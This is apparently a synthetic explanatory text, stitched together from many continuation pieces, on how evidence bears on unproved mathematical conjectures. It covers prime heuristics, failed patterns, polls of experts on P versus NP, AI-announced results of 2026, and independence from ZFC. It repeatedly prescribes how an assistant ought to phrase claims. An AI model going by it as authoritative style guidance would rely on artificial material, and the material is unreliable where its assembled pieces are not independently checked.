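Multiplying all the corrections together gives about 1.3203. The prediction, which G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1923, is therefore

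number of pairs below N ≈ 1.3203 × ∫₂ᴺ dt/(ln t)².

For one million this gives 6,247 × 1.3203, or about 8,248 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the prediction is about 1% too high.

| Numbers below | Estimate without corrections | Hardy–Littlewood prediction | True number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 46 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,594,294 | 3,425,308 | 3,424,506 |

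At 1,000, the wrong formula fits the count of twin primes better than the Hardy–Littlewood prediction does. By 10¹⁵, according to the counts in Maynard, the Hardy–Littlewood prediction is off by less than one pair in a million. *Twin Prime Statistics* (Dubner, 2005) presents statistics that support it up to 10⁶⁰⁰, far beyond the range in which anyone can count every pair.

The method also passes tests on other patterns, with no constants to adjust. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, applies it to pairs of primes that differ by 210. Because 210 is divisible by 3, 5 and 7, the corrections for those primes change, and the formula predicts 3.2 times as many pairs as for twin primes. It predicts 10,960,950 pairs below one billion, and the actual count is 10,958,370.

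### Why a large exception to Goldbach's conjecture is unlikely

Caldwell adapts the method to Goldbach's conjecture by replacing n and n + 2 with two numbers that add up to a given even number. Just beyond 4 × 10¹⁸, where the record computer check stopped, the formula predicts more than 10¹⁵ ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. For an even number to be an exception, every pair of numbers that adds up to it would have to include at least one non-prime. If the pairs are independent, the probability of that is below e^(−10¹⁵). Adding the probabilities for all larger even numbers makes almost no difference, because the predicted number of ways keeps growing.

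The model leaves room for exceptions among small numbers. For example, 100 has only six such sums, so an exception of about that size would not have been very surprising. But computers have checked this range, and the model provides evidence about the numbers too large for them to check.

Even so, the tiny probability above is not the probability that Goldbach's conjecture is false, because it covers only the chance of an unlucky outcome. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, distinguish two reasons why such an estimate might be wrong. The model may be right but the outcome unlucky, or someone may find a connection that the model left out. As an example of the second, the same reasoning without the corrections predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is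 even.

### Patterns that held for a long time and then failed

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, however far you count, the numbers with an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) never outnumber those with an odd number. The conjecture holds for hundreds of millions of cases and first fails at 906,150,257.

The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, concerns a similar tally that leaves out every number divisible by a square above 1. The conjecture is that the difference between the "even" and "odd" totals up to n is always smaller than √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding a specific exception, and a later search of every number up to 10¹⁶ found none.

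In both cases a probabilistic model would have given reason to doubt the conjecture. If even and odd behaved like heads and tails, each side would repeatedly take the lead, and the difference would exceed √n infinitely often. An assistant that reports a long run of successful checks should therefore also say whether there is reason to expect the pattern to continue.

The first counterexample to a conjecture can be very large, as it is for the conjecture that the logarithmic integral always overestimates the number of primes. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the estimate is sometimes too low. In 1933 Stanley Skewes, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, showed that this first happens below 10 to the power 10 to the power 10³⁴, now known as Skewes's number. Later work lowered this bound to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

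Small cases mislead here because a steady bias keeps the estimate too high. In Littlewood's argument, the fluctuations that eventually overcome the bias grow relative to it only about as fast as ln ln ln x, which is about 1.3 at 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Even a computer check up to 10¹⁹, which is a very large computation, therefore covers very little of the range that matters.

### Models that gave wrong answers

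Harald Cramér's 1936 model, the simplest probabilistic model of the primes, includes each number n independently with probability 1/ln n and makes no corrections for small primes. It predicts that a stretch of length (ln x)³ near a large x contains very nearly (ln x)² primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved this false by showing that infinitely many such stretches contain too many primes by at least some fixed percentage, and infinitely many contain too few. The cause is again small primes, whose multiples take up more of some short stretches than of others.

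Cramér's model also predicts that the largest gap between primes up to x is about (ln x)². Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, compare this with a model by Andrew Granville that accounts for divisibility by small primes, which Cramér's ignores, and predicts gaps at least 1.12 times as long. Up to 10¹⁸, the largest gap relative to (ln x)² is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, with a ratio of only 0.92. This fits Cramér's prediction better than Granville's, despite the flaw in Cramér's model. A model can therefore be reliable for counting twin primes, once corrected, and still be doubtful for the longest gaps.

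Plausible conjectures can contradict each other. Hardy and Littlewood proposed that any pattern of spacings between primes occurs infinitely often unless some prime rules it out. They also proposed that no stretch of k consecutive large numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to k. In 1972, Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true. The second conjecture seems natural because primes become rarer as numbers grow, and by 1974 other mathematicians had verified it up to k = 500.

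Caldwell gives Tony Forbes's example of the conflict, a pattern of 4,954 numbers that spans a distance of 48,098 and that no prime rules out. There are fewer than 4,954 primes up to 48,098, so if the pattern ever consists entirely of large primes, the second conjecture is false. Most mathematicians expect that it is false. But Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever compute a counterexample, in which case numerical checks would keep supporting a false statement.

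### Two attempts to make the reasoning exact

Christiano and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, wanted rules for heuristic arguments as precise as the rules for proofs. They start from the *presumption of independence*. If you know the averages of two quantities X and Y and have no reason to think they are related, you estimate the average of XY by multiplying the two averages. You revise the estimate if someone later finds a relation.

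"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" proposes a program called a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a probability. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The estimator should satisfy six conditions. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, it should respect proofs, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. The paper's authors knew of no estimator that satisfies all six.

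The treatment of Fermat's last theorem in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* shows how a heuristic estimate can be revised. The presumption of independence first gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution. Checking a small case lowers this to 2.3%. Accounting for multiples of a solution, which are also solutions, lowers it to 1.4%, and two further corrections raise it to 2.2%.

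For cubes, the same method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which had a 5% chance under this method. Algebra shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore none at all, and this argument changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

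The heuristic can also be right when a respected conjecture is wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence suggests that there are infinitely many solutions but that they are very rare. The smallest, found in 1988, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

An assistant can use this work to describe a heuristic argument clearly, by naming the events the argument treats as unrelated and saying that an unnoticed relation between them would change the answer. The work doesn't offer a procedure for calculating how much to believe a conjecture. Christiano and colleagues show that a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and that someone who selects arguments carefully can usually mislead an estimator. A sequel, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), adds the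 condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

The other attempt concerns a more general problem. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for doubt about mathematics, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be certain of it without doing any calculation.

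*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes reasoners that have not had time to work everything out. It treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a quickly computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits over time by trading at these prices.

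Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this condition. It learns many patterns in theorems before it can prove the theorems. If there is no quick way to predict the digits of pi, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that even sentences that cannot be proved can keep a probability above zero, so the algorithm's probabilities are not simply bets on whether someone will find a proof.

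These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They begin by asking how much Zhang's theorem should raise a person's confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but their algorithm gives no usable figure. Christiano and colleagues add that a logical inductor would respond to the argument for twin primes given above only after learning from experience that arguments of that type tend to be right.

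Neither approach can yet turn the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture into a justified percentage. An assistant that says the conjecture is "99% likely" should present the figure as its own confidence, not as the result of a calculation.

### What an assistant should report

A useful answer states the kind of evidence, how far it extends, and how evidence of that kind can fail. The number of experts who find the evidence convincing is a separate fact.

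| Kind of evidence | What to report | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finite check | "Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸." | The first exception may lie further out, as it did for Pólya's conjecture. |
| Probabilistic model | "A model of the primes predicts infinitely many pairs, and its count below one million is within about 1%." | The model may leave out a connection between the events, as with cubes in Fermat's last theorem. |
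| Weaker theorem | "Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, as of 3 September 2026." | The method may be unable to reach the full statement. |
| Analogy | "The corresponding statement for polynomials is a theorem." | The two settings may differ at exactly the point that matters. |
| True consequence | "The conjecture implies a result that was later proved independently." | A false conjecture can also have true consequences, as the Mertens conjecture did. |

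The extent needs a date, because it can change quickly, as the record for prime gaps did in 2026.

A short answer doesn't need every row. If someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes, an assistant that has checked for recent results could say: "Probably, but I know of no proof. A simple model of how the primes are distributed predicts infinitely many pairs, and its predictions match the counts very closely. The model would be wrong if the primes had some structure that nobody has noticed."

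## What does it mean that experts believe a conjecture?

For most conjectures, nobody has surveyed the experts, so the claim that "most experts believe it" is usually not based on a count. An exception is whether P equals NP, on which William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled other computer scientists three times. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly.

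The question is still open. On 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches to it and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Five days earlier, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) had reported talk of AI results too dangerous to publish, but rumours don't change a problem's public status.

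### Gasarch's three polls

For *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002), Gasarch posted to newsgroups for theorists and emailed those whose addresses he had, and 100 people answered. For the 2012 poll, he asked more than 200 theorists by email and through blogs, and 152 replied. The third poll, which appears to be the latest, ran on SurveyMonkey in 2018 and drew 124 replies. Gasarch reported it in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019.

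| Poll | Replies | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Neither | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 14 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 0 | 88% |

The share of all respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2018, mainly because fewer people declined to choose a side. Among those who chose one, the share hardly changed, so the rise doesn't show a growing consensus. In 2002, 22 respondents offered no opinion and 4 expected the question to be independent of the axioms. In 2018 the website offered only "yes" and "no", and Gasarch suspects that people felt obliged to pick one.

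Another question in the same polls, whether P equals BPP, shows how much this can matter. P equals BPP means roughly that random numbers never let a computer solve a problem substantially faster. In 2012, all 13 people who answered thought this was true. In 2018, 94 people answered and only 65% agreed. Gasarch knew of no new evidence against the claim, so the most likely explanation is that people with no settled view had started to answer.

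The respondents were people Gasarch could reach who chose to reply, not a random sample of the field. Of the 94 who stated their highest degree in 2018, 61 had a doctorate. Gasarch also picked out the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem, and reports that 99% of them chose P ≠ NP, against 87% of the rest. The 99% is the strongest figure in the polls, but the group was probably small. Gasarch doesn't give its size, though most of his other percentages fit a group of about 13, in which case "99%" must mean all of them.

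Most experts believe that P does not equal NP, but papers claiming to settle the question more often conclude that it does. A post on Richard Lipton and Ken Regan's blog, *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), counts 116 claimed solutions on a list that Gerhard Woeginger kept until 2016. Of these, 62 concluded that P equals NP and 49 that it does not. Regan suggests that it is easier to imagine finding one fast algorithm than ruling out every possible one. An assistant that judged expert opinion by the number of papers on each side would wrongly conclude that most experts believe P equals NP.

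A vote also gives little information about how sure the voter is. Fortnow, who voted for P ≠ NP, compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is alive. Dmytro Taranovsky voted the same way but wrote of "substantial uncertainty", and the two votes count the same. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers notes in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) that mathematicians use words like "probably" and might, if pressed, turn them into betting odds. Gasarch's polls didn't ask for odds, so "88% of respondents believe it" does not mean "it has an 88% chance of being true".

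In 2018 Gasarch also asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists telling them that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of 89 people, 17 would guess P = NP. This is consistent with their original vote, because a fast algorithm could turn up at any time but a proof that none exists seemed a long way off, so news of a sudden solution would make P = NP more likely.

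### How often has belief been right?

On 1 November 2026 Gasarch scored his own record on Computational Complexity. He had believed four conjectures about the difficulty of computing things, and was now "1-for-4". The Unique Games Conjecture had turned out to be true, but three others that he had described two years earlier as widely believed were false:

- The 3SUM conjecture says that no method for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero is substantially faster than n² steps, where n is the length of the list. Anthropic found one that takes about n^1.9992.
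- The APSP conjecture says the same about n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. For whole-number distances, Anthropic found a method that takes about n^2.9995.
- The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. It says that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI found an algorithm whose time grows more slowly than that.

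The 3SUM conjecture failed by very little. For a list of a million numbers, the better exponent saves about 1%, before any overhead. Relying on the conjecture to decide whether to look for a practical shortcut would have done no harm, but theorems that depend on it now have a false assumption.

Much of the support for these conjectures was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and the support for P ≠ NP is of the same kind. Richard Karp, one of the founders of the subject, told Gasarch in 2002 that the only argument he could offer was "the failure of all efforts to place specific NP-complete problems in P". A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands, whereas Gasarch knew of only 15 to 20 problems that have a faster method exactly when 3SUM does.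 Failure on so many NP-complete problems is better evidence, though much of it may come from the same people using the same techniques.

A recent number theory proof shows why failed searches can mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that certain hypothetical exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, called Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the original proof took eight pages and Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to five. Experts had missed a five-page argument for decades, so they could also have missed a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford drew the opposite conclusion, that a proof so hard to find and so easy to check strongly suggests P ≠ NP. But the proof was hard for people to find, whereas P ≠ NP is a claim about every possible algorithm.

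None of this refutes P ≠ NP. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is still far slower than polynomial time, and Fortnow says his belief has not wavered. But the recent failures are a reason to trust this kind of evidence somewhat less.

One in four is also not a general success rate, since Gasarch chose these four because he liked them. Three weeks later, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says people had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Adding VP ≠ VNP to the list would make the rate two in five.

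Beliefs can also rest on taste. Gasarch thought that n^2.25 might be the best possible running time for multiplying n × n matrices because it was "pretty". In November, OpenAI proved that it is the best possible for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic. The previous best known running time for multiplying two n-digit numbers, n log n, had looked just as pretty, but OpenAI beat it by a tiny factor.

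### Six famous problems

No comparable poll seems to exist for the problems that attracted the most attention in 2026, and the record of what experts expected consists of individual remarks. The remarks about the Riemann hypothesis mostly agree. Improbable Research's *How Mathematicians wonder* (2012) quotes Ricardo Pérez Marco's impression of "an overwhelming opinion in favor of it". But *guess which way* (2024), another post on Lipton and Regan's blog, expressed uncertainty about whether everyone thought it likely, and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1962 that he believed it to be false. These remarks support saying that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but they don't support giving a percentage.

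Opinion on the other problems is harder to reconstruct. Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture in 1946. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Erdős offered a prize for either a proof or a disproof. A sofic group is, roughly, a system of symmetries that rearrangements of finite sets can imitate as closely as you like. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubts that many experts, or even any, strongly believed that all groups are sofic, although OpenAI called its result "a counterexample to the soficity conjecture".

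| Problem | What experts expected | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture: among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n | Erdős proposed it as true; wider opinion not measured | False. OpenAI announced a disproof on 20 May. |
| Jacobian conjecture: if a polynomial map passes a standard test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map reverses it | Not measured | False. Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample on 19 July, found with Claude. |
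| Are all groups sofic? | Not measured; probably no strong belief | No. OpenAI announced a non-sofic group on 1 August. |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Not measured; Gasarch expected a proof, but not for 10 to 20 years | True. OpenAI proved it. |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not measured; most remarks say true | True. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. |
| Invariant subspace problem: does every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable Hilbert space map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself? | Not measured | No. Anthropic posted a counterexample on 2 December. |

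Experts who are right that a conjecture is true can still badly misjudge when it will be proved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a comment saying that a week before the proof, forecasters expected one in 2035. An assistant shouldn't treat a remark such as "nobody expects a proof soon" as evidence that a problem is still open.

### Are AI systems mostly finding counterexamples?

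On 12 August 2026 Gowers observed that language models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. The cases were the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group, and a result in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in large enough structures. If these cases were typical, they would suggest that mathematicians believe too many conjectures.

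Gowers reserves the word "counterexample" for an object that disproves something people had good reason to believe, so whether a result qualifies depends on what people believed beforehand. By that standard, the non-sofic group is only an example. The Ramsey result was a counterexample for the many people who had expected the relevant numbers to grow only exponentially, but not for Gowers, who had weakly expected the opposite.

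Another explanation, unrelated to how often conjectures are false, is that language models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many attempts quickly, which suits some ways of searching for an object with unusual properties. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* judges that four of the eight search methods Gowers lists benefit from a large number of attempts. The refutations of the 3SUM and APSP conjectures and the exponential time hypothesis also fit the pattern, since one algorithm is enough to refute the claim that no such algorithm exists.

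Gowers expected the observation to become outdated quickly, and it did. By the end of November, AI systems had also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis.

Famous results are a poor sample because companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. Terence Tao said in a lecture, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), "Successes are announced and failures are not." Three studies from 2026 instead fix the list of problems in advance.

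Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to filter out those that were not open. They then drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. Three OpenAI models tried the conjectures in turn, with the strongest model last, and each tried only those the earlier ones had left unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

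No expert checked the answers, so these results do not establish that 35% of new conjectures are false. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer, and 84% passed. Many of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another offered a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample". The people who posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. An assistant reporting a result like this should say that the conjecture is false as written, and that a corrected version may still be open.

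The share of proofs also rose as the easier conjectures dropped out. The first model proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs, and the last proposed 6 counterexamples and 11 proofs. The numbers are small, and the last model was also the strongest, but these results don't suggest that the harder conjectures are mostly false.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) takes 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and requires a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, which a computer can check. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture. However, an earlier team had asked a language model to choose conjectures that were interesting, suited to automated proof and not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the 492, and 47% concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references. Few experts can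 have had any opinion about such conjectures.

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 most interesting and difficult ones that were still open. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. These problems are much closer to the conjectures on which experts have opinions, but two solutions are too few to show how often those opinions are right.

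The headline scores in both of these benchmarks also count proofs and disproofs together. To measure how reliable expert belief is, someone would have to record experts' opinions on a fixed list of conjectures and wait for those conjectures to be settled. None of the three studies did this. An assistant can report that experts believe a conjecture, but it has no good basis for saying how often such beliefs turn out to be true.

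### Can an assistant simply assert a well-supported conjecture?

The case for asserting Goldbach's conjecture without a hedge is better than it may seem. People flatly assert many things that nobody has proved mathematically, such as that smoking causes cancer. The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is also very strong, and a hedge could make it sound more doubtful than it is. Mathematicians sometimes drop the hedge too. In his August post, Gowers writes of understanding "why Goldbach's conjecture is true", although he makes clear that nobody has proved it.

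The best-known argument against this comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that one should assert something only if one knows it. Suppose you hold one ticket in a huge lottery that has already been drawn, but neither of us has heard the result. I can be almost certain that your ticket lost, but it still seems wrong for me to tell you flatly "your ticket lost". Williamson's explanation is that I don't know it lost, only that it very probably did.

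The evidence makes a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture extremely unlikely but doesn't rule one out, just as a lottery ticket is extremely unlikely to win but could. Unlike the lottery odds, though, the estimate for Goldbach's conjecture depends on a model that could be wrong.

Williamson's rule alone doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't say that knowledge in mathematics requires a proof. Someone could argue that the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture already amounts to knowledge, just as the evidence that smoking causes cancer does. Other philosophers require less than knowledge. Jennifer Lackey has argued that a speaker may assert a claim if it is reasonable to believe, and by that rule an assistant could have asserted the exponential time hypothesis in September 2026, a month before OpenAI refuted it.

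Whether an assistant should state a conjecture flatly depends on how people will understand the sentence. A student who takes a flat statement to mean that a proof exists is misled even if the conjecture is true. Gowers's readers ran no such risk, because he was writing for people who know that Goldbach's conjecture is unproved.

A hedge avoids this, but different hedges make different claims. Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk point out in *Hedged Assertion* (2020) that philosophers had studied almost nothing but unhedged statements, and ask what exactly a hedge weakens. One natural answer is that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing it, and a hedge withdraws that. "I think P ≠ NP" then reports only the speaker's opinion, which is of little use when the speaker is a language model. "Most complexity theorists think P ≠ NP" is a claim about people, and Gasarch's polls support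 it. An assistant can state it without any further hedge:

"As of 3 December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have settled whether P equals NP. Most complexity theorists think they differ, including 109 of the 124 people who answered a 2018 poll. Their main reason is that nobody has found a fast method for any of thousands of equivalent problems."

For most other conjectures there is no poll to cite, and the assistant should say whose impression it is passing on.

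Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright object to applying such strict rules to science. In *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by Their Authors* (2021), they use the physicist William Henry Bragg's early twentieth-century work to argue that researchers may properly publish conclusions they neither know nor believe. Science progresses partly because people propose ideas for others to test, and it would lose many of those ideas if everyone waited for certainty. Similarly, András Salamon, one of Gasarch's respondents, voted for P ≠ NP but aims to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P equals NP.

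Dang and Bright's argument depends on readers who know that a paper is a contribution to a debate and can test its claims. A student who asks an assistant whether P = NP usually wants to know where the debate stands, and may be unable to test the answer. With a researcher like Salamon, an assistant can argue for P = NP as forcefully as it likes, provided both know that the assistant is exploring an assumption.

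## What should be said when standard axioms cannot settle a statement?

Mathematicians have known since 1963 that the standard axioms, ZFC, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. "Nobody knows" is therefore a poor answer to whether the hypothesis is true, because it leaves out this theorem. "It is neither true nor false" goes beyond the theorem, because philosophers dispute whether the hypothesis has a truth value. For P versus NP, independence is only a conjecture. A few people who answered Gasarch's 2002 poll expected the problem to be independent of the axioms, but nobody knows whether they were right.

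### What "independent" means

A statement is independent of a set of axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. The usual way to show this is to find two systems that obey the axioms, one in which the statement holds and one in which it fails.

The axioms for a *group* give a simple example. A group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the whole numbers (including negative ones) with addition. The axioms require, among other things, that every combination can be undone, but they don't settle whether order matters. Adding 3 and then 5 is the same as adding 5 and then 3. Rearrangements of three cards also form a group, but swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives a different result from doing those swaps in the opposite order. So the statement "order never matters" is independent of the group axioms.

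A claim of independence depends on the choice of axioms and on the assumption that they are consistent, though speakers often leave both out. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so nothing is independent of them. Gödel proved that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so nobody can remove this assumption by working within ZFC.

Assuming that axioms are consistent is sometimes not enough to show that they cannot settle a statement. Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, discusses the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this statement, but it might still prove the statement's negation, because consistent axioms can prove false things. To rule that out, logicians assume that PA is *1-consistent*, which means that it never proves that a number with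 some checkable property exists while also proving, one number at a time, that 0, 1, 2 and all the rest lack it. Cheng points out that a 2025 paper by Picollo and Waxman assumed only consistency here.

Anyone who thinks the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers already accepts these assumptions, so an assistant rarely needs to mention them to a student. But an assistant that states the theorem in full should copy its assumptions exactly.

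### The continuum hypothesis

Georg Cantor proposed that two sets have the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because you can pair each n with 2n. Cantor proved in 1874 that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, so there are more real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory*, in 1878 he conjectured that no set has a size in between, which is called the continuum hypothesis.

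Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, announcing the result in 1938 and publishing it in full in 1940. Inside any universe of sets that obeys ZFC, he built a smaller universe in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula can define from those already there. He proved that this smaller universe also obeys ZFC, and that it contains so few real numbers and sets of real numbers that the continuum hypothesis holds in it. If ZFC refuted the hypothesis, the hypothesis would fail there too.

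In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis either, by enlarging a universe of sets instead of shrinking it. He added so many new real numbers that a set of intermediate size appeared. Adding sets can break the axioms or create new pairings that make two different sizes equal. Cohen's method, *forcing*, avoids this by choosing new numbers with no special features. Every fact about the enlarged universe follows from facts about the old universe and some finite piece of information about the new numbers.

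The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* explains that both theorems assume only that ZFC is consistent. Forcing also shows that ZFC does not settle how many intermediate sizes there are if the hypothesis fails. There could be exactly one, two or seventeen.

### Unprovable from which axioms?

Some statements are independent of PA but are theorems of ZFC. The best known is Goodstein's theorem, from 1944, which concerns a procedure that starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For example, 40 is 2⁵ + 2³, where 5 is 2² + 1 and 3 is 2 + 1. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 40 into 22,876,792,455,041. The second step writes the result in the same way using powers of 3, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on.

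Goodstein's theorem says that the procedure eventually reaches 0 from any starting number. From 3 it gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits.

The proof uses *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. At each step, replacing the current base with ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers, gives an ordinal. Changing the base from 2 to 3 doesn't change this ordinal, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever, so the procedure must stop.

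Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove the theorem for any particular starting number, because that takes only a finite calculation, however long.

The Paris–Harrington principle, from 1977, is similar. Any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this to larger groups and more complicated relationships, and PA can prove the version for finite groups. Paris and Harrington numbered the people and also required the smaller group to have at least as many members as the lowest number in it. PA cannot prove that a large enough starting group always contains such a smaller group, but ZFC can.

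The table assumes that PA and ZFC prove only true statements about whole numbers.

| Statement | Status in PA | Status in ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes | Proved | Proved |
| Goodstein's theorem | Independent | Proved |
| Paris–Harrington principle | Independent | Proved |
| PA is consistent | Independent | Proved |
| ZFC is consistent | Independent | Independent |
| Continuum hypothesis | PA has no way to state it | Independent |

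An assistant that calls Goodstein's theorem "true but unprovable" is wrong, because mathematicians have proved it. An accurate sentence is "Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but the usual axioms of set theory can."

### "Undecidable", "open" and "unknowable"

Logicians often call an independent statement "undecidable", but computer scientists use the word for a family of questions that no single program can answer correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question for all programs.

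A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in the sense that no algorithm answers it. If Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false, then either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even though nobody knows which. Because "undecidable" can also mean that the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, an assistant can avoid ambiguity by saying "independent of ZFC" for a statement and "no algorithm can solve this in every case" for a family of questions.

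If ZFC could correctly settle whether each program stops, a computer could answer every such question by searching through all possible proofs. Turing showed that no computer can do this, so ZFC must leave some of these questions unsettled. One concerns a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does.

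"Open" can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the continuum hypothesis "one of the most central open problems in set theory", decades after Cohen's theorem. "Open" here means that people are still asking whether the hypothesis is true and whether new axioms could show it. An assistant that repeats the phrase without explaining it may lead a student to think that someone could still prove the hypothesis from ZFC. It is clearer to say that ZFC is known not to settle the hypothesis, and that people are still investigating whether it is true.

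Mathematicians can sometimes know whether a statement is true even when it is independent of a given set of axioms. Goodstein's theorem is independent of Peano arithmetic, but mathematicians know it is true because they have proved it from other axioms.

### If Goldbach's conjecture is independent, it is true

For some statements, a proof of independence would also show that the statement is true. Goldbach's conjecture is one of them.

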